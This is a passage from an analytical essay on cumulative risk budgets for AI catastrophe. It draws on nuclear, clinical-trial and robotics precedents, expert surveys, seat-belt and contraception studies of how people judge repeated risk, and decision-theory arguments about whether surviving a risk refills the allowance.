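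Once the final look has used the last of the 5 percent, the researchers cannot recruit more patients and test again within the same allowance. The accounting is exact because they calculate the probabilities for a hypothetical drug with no effect, using the known behaviour of random samples, and don't have to estimate how dangerous the trial is. An AI regulator has no such reference case for a model that might cause a catastrophe.

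### Robot planning: what caution costs

Planning software for robots and drones often has to find a route that keeps the probability of a collision anywhere along the way below some limit. The usual method gives each step of the route a share of that limit, with the shares adding up to no more than the limit itself. If every step stays within its share, then by the union bound the whole route stays within the limit.

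Some software moves risk between the steps, which engineers call *risk allocation*. A robot needs almost none of its share to cross an open yard but may need several times its share to get through a narrow doorway. Moving the unused risk to the doorway can make an otherwise forbidden route permissible. This follows the same logic as the planner's rule that the last bit of risk should bring the same benefit in every period.

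Adding probabilities overstates the risk only slightly if the errors at each step are independent. With a limit of 1 percent split evenly over ten steps, the true risk is 0.9955 percent. But a robot's errors often persist. Suppose that a robot drives along a wall for ten steps and its sideways position is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. To keep the risk at 0.1 percent per step, its planned path must stay about 31 centimetres from the wall. If the error is the same at every step, because a sensor is misaligned, the robot either hits the wall at the first step or never does, so the total risk is 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit. A distance of about 23 centimetres would have been enough to keep the total risk at 1 percent.

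The robot gives up 8 centimetres of space, which could matter in a narrow corridor. If the software cannot find a route within the limit, the robot has to wait or ask for help, which usually does little harm. Stopping an AI project that was well within its allowance would do more harm, and a regulator could easily make that mistake when one unknown flaw runs through many successive models.

### AI frameworks that speak of a budget

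Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, borrow their method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A developer first sets a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues compare this tolerance to a budget that developers may "spend" as they build models and may divide among capabilities. A company that wants to improve its model's coding skills might reserve a larger share for the risk of cyberattacks.

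Campos and colleagues then translate the tolerance into things a company can measure. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs a certain level of security to keep the risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent per year. If a developer cannot reach the required level of protection, it must pause development. They acknowledge that nobody can yet put reliable numbers on the link between test scores and risk.

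A tolerance of 1 percent per year is a hazard ceiling, although it is called a budget, and the passages that set it out give no rule for combining years. At exactly 1 percent a year, the cumulative probability is 9.6 percent after ten years. Another example allows at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which permits up to a 65 percent chance of at least one such attack over ten years.

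A cumulative limit is less necessary for economic damage. A 1 percent annual chance of losing $500 million costs $5 million a year on average, or $50 million over ten years. That sum is exact because the economy can suffer the loss more than once. Campos and colleagues prefer to state tolerances for this kind of harm as probability times severity. A regulator could not add up extinction risk this way, because extinction can happen only once.

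If a developer allots 0.4 percent a year to cyberattacks, 0.3 percent to biological weapons and 0.3 percent to loss of control, the total is at most 1 percent a year, even if the risks are linked. But Campos and colleagues also suggest that companies keep a register of risks, in which each entry would give the level for the riskiest model, not the sum across models. Three models that each carry an independent 1 percent risk of the same harm would appear in the register as 1 percent, though their combined risk is 2.97 percent.

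### Limits per year and per decision

Most industrial limits cited as precedents for AI are also rates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries that use two thresholds require companies to reduce risks between them as far as is reasonably practicable. Over a 40-year plant life, risk at the upper limit would add up to only 0.4 percent. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap is also a rate, but the risk it allows adds up to tens of percent within a few years.

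Koessler and colleagues also consider limits on single decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. They imagine a company that accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, which is a small risk on its own. One such release a month for ten years would add 1.2 percent, and ten companies doing the same would add about 11 percent, even though every release stayed within a limit of 0.01 percent per decision.

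In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with thresholds for what a model can do, such as help to make a weapon, but not for how likely harm may be. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by capability. Early in 2025, Campos and colleagues found no developer that explicitly set a tolerance of the kind they propose. At that time, therefore, there were no developers' figures to add up into a cumulative probability. Companies have since revised their policies.

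The provisions of the EU AI Act that Koessler and colleagues cite give neither a probability nor a period over which to count it. The Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk, and calls for measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks. For high-risk systems, it requires that the remaining risk be judged acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues do not think companies should follow a numerical risk limit mechanically yet, because the estimates are too unreliable and a strict limit rewards companies for producing low ones. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. That is sensible for now, but a capability threshold that keeps each model's risk acceptable does not show the total risk of a series of models.

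### The additive budget in CENTRY

*CENTRY* is more explicit about how it combines risks over time. Its overall budget is the sum of the budgets for datasets, hardware and models, and it does not run down over time. At each step, software estimates how much of the budget each component is using. If the hardware risk falls, the budget it frees is available again at the next step. The budget therefore limits the risk present at each step and does not count risk from earlier steps.

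The operator chooses a number of steps and a total probability that any component exceeds its limit during them, then divides that probability among all the components and steps. The union bound guarantees that the overall probability of exceeding a limit is no greater than the chosen total. For example, if the total is 5 percent over 100 steps and there are three components, the probability is divided into 300 shares, and an equal split allows each component a 1 in 6,000 chance of exceeding its limit at each step.

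If all 300 possible breaches were independent, the true probability of at least one would be 4.88 percent, so the sum would overstate it only slightly. But *CENTRY* assumes that the components' risks change slowly, so a component that is over its limit at one step will probably still be over it at the next. In the extreme case, where a component is over its limit either at every step or at none, the true probability is three chances in 6,000, or 0.05 percent. The operator would then be a hundred times more cautious than intended, for the same reason that the robot with the misaligned sensor kept too far from the wall.

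The guarantee also requires accurate estimates, because the operator has to subtract the possible error in each estimated probability from the corresponding share of the total. With shares of 1 in 6,000, the error must be smaller than that, and doubling the horizon halves the error the method can tolerate. It would be hard to show that a new AI system's estimates are that accurate, since breaches would be too rare for anyone to observe many of them. *CENTRY*'s commentary states that an operator must establish calibration and the feasibility of the limits separately for each system.

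Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the chance of exceeding the limits. A system that always stayed exactly at the limits would still add to its total risk over time, as it would under any hazard ceiling.

*CENTRY* has one cumulative quantity, called "excess-risk-time". It squares the amount by which each component's risk rating is over its limit and adds up the squares for as long as the excess lasts. An excess of 0.2 for four steps and an excess of 0.4 for one step both score 0.16. If the ratings were hazard rates, the longer excess would add 0.8 to the cumulative hazard and the shorter one 0.4. The measure is therefore useful for comparing how well a system recovers from problems, but nobody can convert it into a probability of catastrophe or count it against an allowance.

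### The same methods at tens of percent

Summing probabilities works in industry because the limits are small. The table shows how far the combined probability falls below each limit when many small independent risks add up to exactly that limit.

| Limit on the sum | Example | True risk when the sum reaches the limit | Share of the limit left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Added core damage in one outage | 0.000999995% | 0.0005% |
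| 0.1% | Collisions over a satellite's life | 0.09995% | 0.05% |
| 1% | Collision on a robot's route | 0.995% | 0.5% |
| 40% | AI takeoff under strict assessment | 33.0% | 17.6% |
| 75% | AI takeoff at full speed | 52.8% | 29.7% |

An AI regulator who copied the nuclear method would compare cumulative hazard directly with a 40 percent limit and stop development when the hazard reached 0.40. A 40 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. At a steady hazard rate of 0.02 a month, the regulator would stop development after 20 months instead of about 25.5, whereas the same shortcut shortened the nuclear operator's allowed time by ten seconds.

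Small limits also make errors in the estimates less serious. If a plant's true risk is twice what its engineers calculated, an outage that seems to use the whole limit carries a risk of 2 in 100,000. If an AI regulator lets developers use up a 40 percent allowance, counted exactly, and the true hazard is twice the estimate, the risk is 64 percent. With the plain sum it would be 55 percent, so that shortcut offsets only part of the underestimate.

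The nuclear rules most worth copying are those that would still work if the risk estimates were wrong. They include the 30-day cap, the ban on using the scheme once a safety system loses its function, and the duty to assume a failure has a shared cause until someone rules it out. An AI regulator could pair a cumulative allowance with a fixed review date and a list of protections that a company must keep, whatever risk its assessors calculate.

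## What surveys and experiments show about judging repeated risk

Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk partly from records of how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so a regulator would have to rely on people's judgements. Two large surveys published in 2026 report such judgements, but they define catastrophe so differently that a regulator could not combine their figures in one account. Neither definition matches the catastrophe that an allowance is meant to limit.

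### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons, and they can change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 AI specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

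MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the question it asked experts. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments took no further AI-specific precautions.

Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level of any of ten scales. The top levels included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, a total surveillance state and the global collapse of democracy. Experts rated each risk by its worst kind of harm, so a financial loss above $100 billion with no deaths would count the same as human extinction.

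For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within the five years. The highest published figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Its 95 percent confidence interval, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, reflects only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and does not account for errors that most of them share.

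The table combines the 18 risks into one figure in three ways. The first row uses the 10 percent threshold, the second uses the published averages, and the third uses the 5 percent threshold.

| Risks combined | Added | Compounded, if independent | If they all happen together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 risks at 10% each | 180% | 85.0% | 10% |
| The five rated most severe | 89.9% | 63.0% | 21.5% |
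| All 24 at 5% each, the minimum if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions | 120% | 70.8% | 5% |

Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent would have a combined log-survival loss of 1.90, nearly three times a 50 percent allowance. If they always happened together, the loss would be 0.105, or about 15 percent of that allowance. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the risks are linked. They warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that the 18 figures don't imply a high probability of at least one catastrophe.

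The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Competition between developers, another of the five, is mainly a cause of the others, since a race can push a company to release an unsafe system that does another kind of harm.

The sum of 180 percent means that, on average, there would be a catastrophe in 1.8 of the 18 categories, though one disaster could count in several categories.

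People can easily leave out the broad definition when they repeat the figures. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The article gives the full definition further down, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would mistake a figure that includes purely financial losses for a forecast of mass death. Counting the 21.5 percent as existential risk would repeat that mistake, because nobody asked the experts how much of it was extinction.

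Saeri and colleagues also describe their panel as specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters* do, who are people chosen for their past accuracy. Some of the experts volunteered through a public form, and these volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues.

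### Forecasts of mass death

The second survey used a narrower definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts about AI every month. The ninth wave of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also went to superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

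The forecasters estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. They did this for two scenarios. In one, AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, AI can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
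|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the highest figure for 2030 is less than a twentieth of the Delphi study's 21.5 percent. Killing a tenth of humanity means more than 800 million deaths, so the gap partly reflects different definitions. But the two surveys' results also seem to differ for smaller disasters. The median expert in the second survey gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Together, these two answers imply a chance of about 16 percent by 2031.

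At least five of the Delphi study's single categories have a higher probability than that by 2030, although 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. This may partly be because the Delphi question covered intangible harms and did not require a single event, so a loss of $100 billion could build up through years of ordinary fraud. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while the other survey reports medians.

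The forecasts of mass death are easier to count against a cumulative allowance because they can be divided into consecutive periods. With rapid progress, the forecast risk is 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If no such event happens before each period begins, the risk is 4/99, or 4.0 percent, from 2031 to 2050 and 5/95, or 5.3 percent, from 2051 to 2100. The log-survival losses for the three periods are 0.010, 0.041 and 0.054, which add up to 0.105, the loss for a 10 percent risk. Spread evenly within each period, the risk is about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent a year after that.

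This calculation treats three medians as one person's forecast, although each may have come from a different expert. The entries also leave out part of what an AI allowance covers. They would count a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity and left the rest free to recover, but not an AI system that took control of the world and left most people alive. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. That estimate is closer to what an allowance limits, but it also leaves out a loss of control that people survive.

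### Risk per year, per decade and per event

A published probability of 5 percent could mean different things. If it is the risk per year, the total over ten years is 40 percent. If it is the risk per decade, the yearly risk is about 0.5 percent. If it is the risk from each major training run, the total over five runs is 23 percent.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses past events to estimate the danger from superhuman AI. Because some dangers recur and others come once, it gives separate figures for the risk over ten years, over fifty years and from a single event, such as a particular invention. The ten-year risk will usually be the lowest and the risk from the event the highest, since the event's effects can come after the fifty years are over.

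The estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which past events one uses and how one interprets them. If the risk is constant over the fifty years, 1 in 6 means about 0.4 percent a year. If it all comes with the arrival of superhuman AI, the risk is zero in most years and very large in one. In that second case, a regulator who entered 0.4 percent a year would have recorded only a small part of the danger by the time it arrived.

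To convert a risk per event into a risk by a given date, a regulator also needs the probability that the event happens by then. Suppose the arrival of superhuman AI carries a 25 percent risk and has a 40 percent chance of happening by 2030. The risk by 2030 is then 10 percent, and it rises to 25 percent if the regulator learns that superhuman AI is certain to arrive by that year.

Once the time span and the event are clear, a probability can be converted directly into log-survival loss. The table does this for three probabilities that cover the range of the AI debate. The highest is the AI Futures Project's figure for development at full speed.

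| Published probability | Log-survival loss | Share of a 50 percent allowance | Yearly risk if spread evenly over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 42% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 1.386 | 200% | 12.9% |

The 75 percent forecast is 15 times the 5 percent one, but it uses 27 times as much of the allowance. For a regulator, choosing between these forecasts involves much more uncertainty than choosing a unit.

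### Seat belts

Even with perfect forecasts, governments and voters would have to decide how much risk to accept, and their answer may depend on whether they see the risk per month or in total. The best-known experiment on this concerns driving. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why so few American motorists wore seat belts although most knew that belts worked.

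They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. Using the same survival product as a risk account, they found that the lifetime risk was about 1 percent for death and 33 percent for at least one disabling injury. (Adding the trips would have given 40 percent for injury.)

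They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw the risks for a single trip and the other for 40,000 trips.

| | Single-trip figures | Lifetime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their use of seat belts (in the lifetime group, to wear them more) | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

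The two groups had not differed beforehand in how often they wore seat belts or how effective they thought belts were. When everyone later saw both versions, 80 percent found the lifetime argument more convincing.

The experiment is seriously flawed as evidence about how the numbers affect people, because each set of figures came with a statement telling readers what to conclude. The single-trip group read that wearing seat belts was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". The difference between the groups may therefore come partly or mostly from the advice. The groups were also small, with about 40 people in each, so the true gap in support for a law could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 44 points.

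Slovic and colleagues also describe a laboratory farming game in which players could insure against five natural hazards. Every policy cost $500, and the expected loss was about the same for each hazard because the rarer ones did more damage. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a hazard with a 25 percent chance of loss, but only 33 percent insured against one with a 0.2 percent chance, even though that loss would have cost them the farm. The players seem to have ignored a ruinous loss because it was unlikely, and dividing a risk into short periods makes a loss in any one period unlikely.

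### How people add up risk

The seat-belt experiment gave people the lifetime total. In ordinary life, and perhaps in a parliament debating a monthly cap on AI risk, people would have to work it out themselves. A drug with a 5 percent yearly risk of a side effect, for example, has about a 23 percent chance of causing it at least once in five years. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reviews the research on how well people do this calculation. In one study of such problems, one or two people in a hundred found the right answer.

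Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, studied how people judge the chance of avoiding pregnancy over time with different contraceptives. Only half of the participants realised the chance falls with each year. Others thought it stayed the same, rose, or went up and down. Many of those who knew it falls underestimated how fast.

Doyle's four studies of 1997, which McCloy and colleagues summarise, asked about both contraceptives and natural disasters. In one problem, a house has a 0.5 percent chance of being hit by a natural hazard in a year, and participants estimated the chance of at least one hit over periods from a month to 50 years. Sixteen percent of those who answered questions about hazards, and 28 percent of those who answered questions about contraceptives, did not see that the chance keeps rising over longer periods. None used the correct method.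 The most popular method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years. Some people who did this gave probabilities above 100 percent, while others abandoned the method when they reached that point.

People who multiply the yearly risk by the number of years are adding up period risks, as *Risk Contracts* does. For the house, that gives 25 percent over 50 years, when the true figure is 22.2 percent. Someone who thinks the risk stays at its yearly level would say 0.5 percent, which is 44 times too low. The second mistake is far more dangerous for public decisions about AI. People who multiply will overstate the long-run total and demand more caution than is justified, but people who don't see that risk accumulates may think a cap of 1 percent a month limits the total to 1 percent.

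Ela (2017) notes that young adults tend to overestimate the chance of pregnancy from a single act of unprotected sex and underestimate the chance from repeated acts. If people judge AI risk the same way, they might be too alarmed by one risky release and too relaxed about a long series of them.

In two experiments, McCloy and colleagues found that people judged repeated risk better when the problem was framed to help them focus on the relevant subset of cases. Writing the risk as "80 out of 100 people" instead of "80 percent" made no reliable difference. To focus on the relevant subset for AI, a regulator could imagine 1,000 worlds and count how many of those still intact are lost in each period.

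### Accepting a monthly limit and rejecting the total

These results suggest that people could approve a limit on risk per period but reject the total it implies. In the forecasts for rapid progress, a risk of 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year adds up to a 10 percent chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people. Many voters might well tolerate the first figure and be horrified by the second. A government that asks for approval of a monthly or yearly cap should therefore publish the total over the whole span beside it.

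People's reaction to the total risk is not necessarily the right one. The lifetime group in the seat-belt experiment saw the risk of 40,000 trips but not the effort of buckling a belt 40,000 times. Both grow with the number of trips, so a belt that is not worth the trouble on one trip is hardly worth it on 40,000. The longer view is useful because it makes people take a small risk seriously, but a fair presentation would also show the total benefits. The benefits of AI accumulate too, and how many of them people live to enjoy depends on the risk.

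Slovic and colleagues thought that motorists and safety officials were each partly justified, since a motorist considers one trip and an official considers a whole population of drivers. An AI company deciding on its next release is in the motorist's position, and a regulator responsible for every company over several years is in the official's.

Experience may push people towards the short view. Each safe trip without a seat belt rewards the driver, who has saved the effort of putting it on and come to no harm. A series of harmless AI releases could reassure developers and voters in the same way. Some of that reassurance would be justified, because when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, safe releases are evidence that it is less dangerous. Drivers have less reason to be reassured, because the risk is already well known from billions of trips and one person's safe record adds almost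 nothing to that knowledge.

The experiments are weak evidence of how people judge extreme AI risks. Participants received a fixed risk as a fact, whereas forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more. A car crash or an unwanted pregnancy happens to one person, and people can learn how common it is from the experience of others. Nobody has experienced human extinction, and an individual cannot avoid it with a precaution like wearing a seat belt. The chance of death on a car trip is also thousands of times smaller than the monthly risks discussed for AI, so reactions to the first may not carry over to the second. Slovic and colleagues also had no assurance that participants' stated intentions would last or change how they drove.

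None of these experiments tested whether people would approve a limit on someone else's dangerous project, or whether AI experts combine risks better than students do. Both surveys collected probabilities for multi-year periods, so they don't show whether the same experts would give monthly risks that compound to the same total. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking half of a panel for the risk per month and the other half for the risk over five years, then asking each half what limit it would accept. If the two limits implied very different totals, a regulator would know that the public's tolerance for AI risk depends on how the question is asked.

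## Whether surviving a risk restores the allowance

Suppose the public has approved an allowance of 10 percent, and developers take a 4 percent risk in the first period. Nothing goes wrong. The developers then ask the regulator how much risk they may take in the second period.

Suppose a regulator promises to keep the total risk of catastrophe to 10 percent, and the world survives a first period that carried a 4 percent risk. Subtraction leaves 6 percent, but the regulator can allow slightly more and still keep the original promise. Out of 1,000 worlds at the start, at most 100 may end. The first period ends 40, so 60 of the remaining 960 may still end, which is 6.25 percent. The developers may ask for the full 10 percent again, on the grounds that the world is as intact as it was at the start.

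| What the regulator does after the first period | Risk allowed in the second period | Total risk, judged from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 4 from 10 | 6% | 9.8% |
| Keeps the original promise exactly | 6.25% | 10% |
| Refills the allowance | 10% | 13.6% |

The difference between 6 and 6.25 percent is the small compounding error that log-survival loss removes. Refilling the allowance makes a much larger difference, which grows with each refill. If developers use a new 10 percent allowance in each of ten periods, the total risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Over fifty periods, it is 99.5 percent.

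A refill rule also has to state when the refill happens. If survival alone triggers it, a developer gets the full allowance back as soon as each project ends. The developer could then split a 50 percent risk into seven steps of about 9.4 percent each and never exceed the 10 percent limit. If the refill comes at fixed intervals, the allowance becomes a hazard ceiling of 10 percent per interval.

A government could announce refills in advance without breaking any promise. An allowance of 10 percent in each of three decades amounts to 27.1 percent over thirty years, and voters can judge that total. The harder case is an unannounced refill that developers request because the world survived.

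### The argument that a survived risk cost nothing

In a 2016 online debate about tradeable risk contracts, one commenter argued that surviving a risk restores the allowance, using the example of a drive to the cinema. On Thursday, the driver expects Friday's drive to add a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. On Saturday, the driver is home, knows the trip did no harm, and has a whole future to allot afresh. By the same reasoning, a player of Russian roulette puts a sixth of their future at stake but still has all of it after surviving.

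During the pandemic, some people measured their exposure in microCOVIDs, each a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and set themselves a weekly budget. *Mildly against COVID risk budgets* (2021) considers a budget of 200 a week and a party that would use all 200, on a day when a visit to a coffee shop has already used 150. Going to the party would therefore break the budget, although its risk amounts to only about an hour of life expectancy and the writer would happily spend an hour driving there. The piece concludes that the coffee shop visit should not affect the decision, because it has made the party neither less fun nor more dangerous, at least for someone who cannot infect anybody else.

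*Risk Budgets vs. Basic Decision Theory*, a post on the same puzzle, gives the argument as a formula. If an activity has benefit U and probability p of causing an infection with harm C, its expected value is U − pC. A person should do it as often as possible if that value is positive and never if it is negative, which leaves no role for a risk budget. The best choice depends on the person's present state, not on how they reached it, so yesterday's risk matters only if it caused an infection.

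The COVID essay makes one exception. A visit to the coffee shop a week earlier could matter, because the visitor might be infectious by now. The equivalent for AI is a risk that is not over. Suppose the 4 percent risk came from releasing a model, and three quarters of it, measured in log-survival loss, lies in the years ahead. The world has survived a risk of only about 1 percent so far. Even someone who thinks surviving a risk restores the allowance must count the remaining 3 percent against the restored one, which leaves 7.2 percent.

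Survival can also be evidence that the technology is safer than people feared, but that lowers only the entries for later projects.

Under the risk contracts proposal, surviving a period does not refill the budget, because the budget measures the probability-weighted share of possible futures that an agent has destroyed. Measured from the starting date, 4 percent of futures ended in the first period, and surviving into one of the others does not change that figure. The commenter and the author were answering different questions: what a survivor should do next, and how much danger the agent had imposed since the account opened.

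### Whether an expected-utility maximiser wants an allowance

An *expected-utility maximiser* multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a society reasons this way and values its survival at 100 units. It can run up to fifty projects, each of which immediately brings 5 units and carries a 4 percent risk of catastrophe.

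The first project has an expected loss of 4 units and a benefit of 5, so the society runs it. If it survives, it faces the same choice and runs the next. The prospect of later projects raises the amount a catastrophe would destroy, but that amount stays below 125 units, so a 4 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of less than 5. The society therefore runs all fifty, at a total risk of 87 percent.

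The society would also have chosen at the start to run all fifty projects. That plan has an expected value of 121.8 units, compared with 102 under a 10 percent allowance, which would stop the society after two projects. If it valued survival at 130 units instead, each project would have an expected cost of at least 5.2 units, and it would refuse even the first. Depending on how much it values survival, the society would choose a total risk of either 87 percent or zero, and it would not choose a 10 percent limit in either case.

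The risk worth taking does have a limit if benefits diminish. In the discussion of *Risk Budgets vs. Basic Decision Theory*, a commenter pointed out that most people wanted company from risky outings during the pandemic, and that a tenth evening with friends adds less than the first. The post's author agreed that if all the activities in a given span can bring at most P in benefits, the risk worth taking in that span is at most P/C. If AI could bring at most 15 units of benefit in a decade and a catastrophe would cost 100, it would not be worth running more than a 15 percent risk in that decade.

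But this limit comes from the benefits, and it renews when they do. People want company again next week, and a new decade brings new uses for AI. Diminishing returns therefore support a cap for each period rather than a fixed total for all time.

The essay's argument succeeds under its own assumptions, because a person who maximises expected utility and trusts their own estimates has no use for a cumulative allowance. Defenders of the allowance can reply that people may reasonably care about the total for its own sake, or that an allowance helps people who cannot calculate and coordinate perfectly.

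### Risk that people have consumed

People who care about the total can break their own plans. The standard demonstration comes from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes his 1968 version. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. In one version of the game, a player who draws an orange ball wins nothing, and a player who draws a white ball chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million.

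Before the draw, many people would plan to take the gamble, since a 10 percent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. After drawing a white ball, some of them would rather have the certain $1 million, even though their plan already covered this case. Lotito defines *dynamic consistency* as carrying out the plan one first adopted, unless one gets new information or makes a mistake.

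A government with an allowance can make the same reversal. Suppose it wants as much benefit as possible within a total risk of 10 percent. It would accept a useful project with a 7 percent risk. If it first had to face an unavoidable 4 percent risk, it would plan to refuse the project, because the total would be 10.7 percent. But if it survives and then considers only future risk, it counts just the project's 7 percent and accepts.

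An expected-utility maximiser cannot reverse its preference in this way because its preferences satisfy the *independence axiom*, which the COVID essay invokes. The axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and some third outcome to a gamble, with the same probabilities, between B and that third outcome. Adding a 4 percent chance of catastrophe to both options should therefore not change which one is better. An allowance violates the axiom whenever earlier danger pushes an otherwise acceptable project over the limit.

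Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended people who break the axiom against the usual objection that their preferences lead them to abandon their own plans. He replied that the objection assumes *consequentialism*, which here means choosing at each point as if the decision started there and past dangers had never existed. People whose preferences depend on the whole gamble would not choose this way. As Lotito quotes him, they regard a risk they have borne as "consumed" rather than irrelevant. The player who drew a white ball still counts the 89 percent chance of getting nothing as part of the gamble, and so keeps to the plan.

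Applying Machina's view to an allowance gives the 6.25 percent answer. The 4 percent danger has passed, but it still counts toward the total the government chose, and the government judges the next project as a continuation of the same gamble.

Lotito compares several ways people with such preferences might choose. Suppose the government with the 10 percent allowance faces two projects, one after the other. Project A has a 4 percent risk and brings 5 units, while project B has a 7 percent risk and brings 3. Running both would break the limit, so the best plan is to run A and skip B.

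| Type of government | What it does | Benefit if the world survives | Total risk from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: refills after surviving and does not foresee this | Runs A, then B | 8 | 10.7% |
| Sophisticated: foresees that it will refill | Skips A, runs B | 3 | 7% |
| Resolute: makes the plan and keeps to it | Runs A, skips B | 5 | 4% |

The sophisticated government knows that if it runs A, it will later want to run B too, so it gives up A to stay within the limit. It ends up with less benefit and more risk than the resolute government. Expecting the allowance to be refilled therefore does harm even if the refill never happens. If a government expected its successor to take a full 10 percent risk regardless of what came before, it could keep the total within 10 percent only by allowing no risk now.

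None of this proves that being resolute is rational. If the resolute government survives A, it refuses a project that it would have accepted if A had never existed. Someone who asks why they should care about a catastrophe that did not happen will not be satisfied to hear that an earlier plan took it into account.

### Whether the promise still binds survivors

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, offer a more direct reason to keep to a plan. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets an indivisible good, and the first person wins. Tossing again would give the first person only a 25 percent chance overall and the other person 75 percent. This would destroy the equal chance, which was a benefit to both.

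A refill resembles the second toss. People were assured at the outset of at least a 90 percent chance of surviving, and a single refill lowers that minimum to 86.4 percent. However, Bradley and Stefánsson do not think every earlier plan should be kept. In a different case, where the person choosing merely prefers known chances to unknown ones, they see no lasting gain from ignoring how the situation has changed.

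Whether an allowance is more like the coin toss plausibly depends on who set it and for whom. Someone who limits a danger only they face can change their mind after surviving without wronging anyone. But if a government obtained public consent by promising a 10 percent total, people may have relied on that promise, for example in deciding not to oppose AI development. They would still have a complaint if the government restored the full allowance after the first period, because they agreed to the first 4 percent on the understanding that at most 6.25 percent would follow.

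Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, take a position between Machina and his critics. They cite the economist Peter Hammond's theorem that anyone who is dynamically consistent and consequentialist must maximise expected utility, if their preferences are otherwise well behaved. They then weaken consequentialism so that a past danger may affect a later choice, but only if escaping it changed the options. If the options are the same as before, the person should choose as before.

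This weaker principle does not require restoring the allowance after an unavoidable danger. At first, every available plan carried at least the 4 percent risk. After survival, a plan with no risk is available, so the options have improved.

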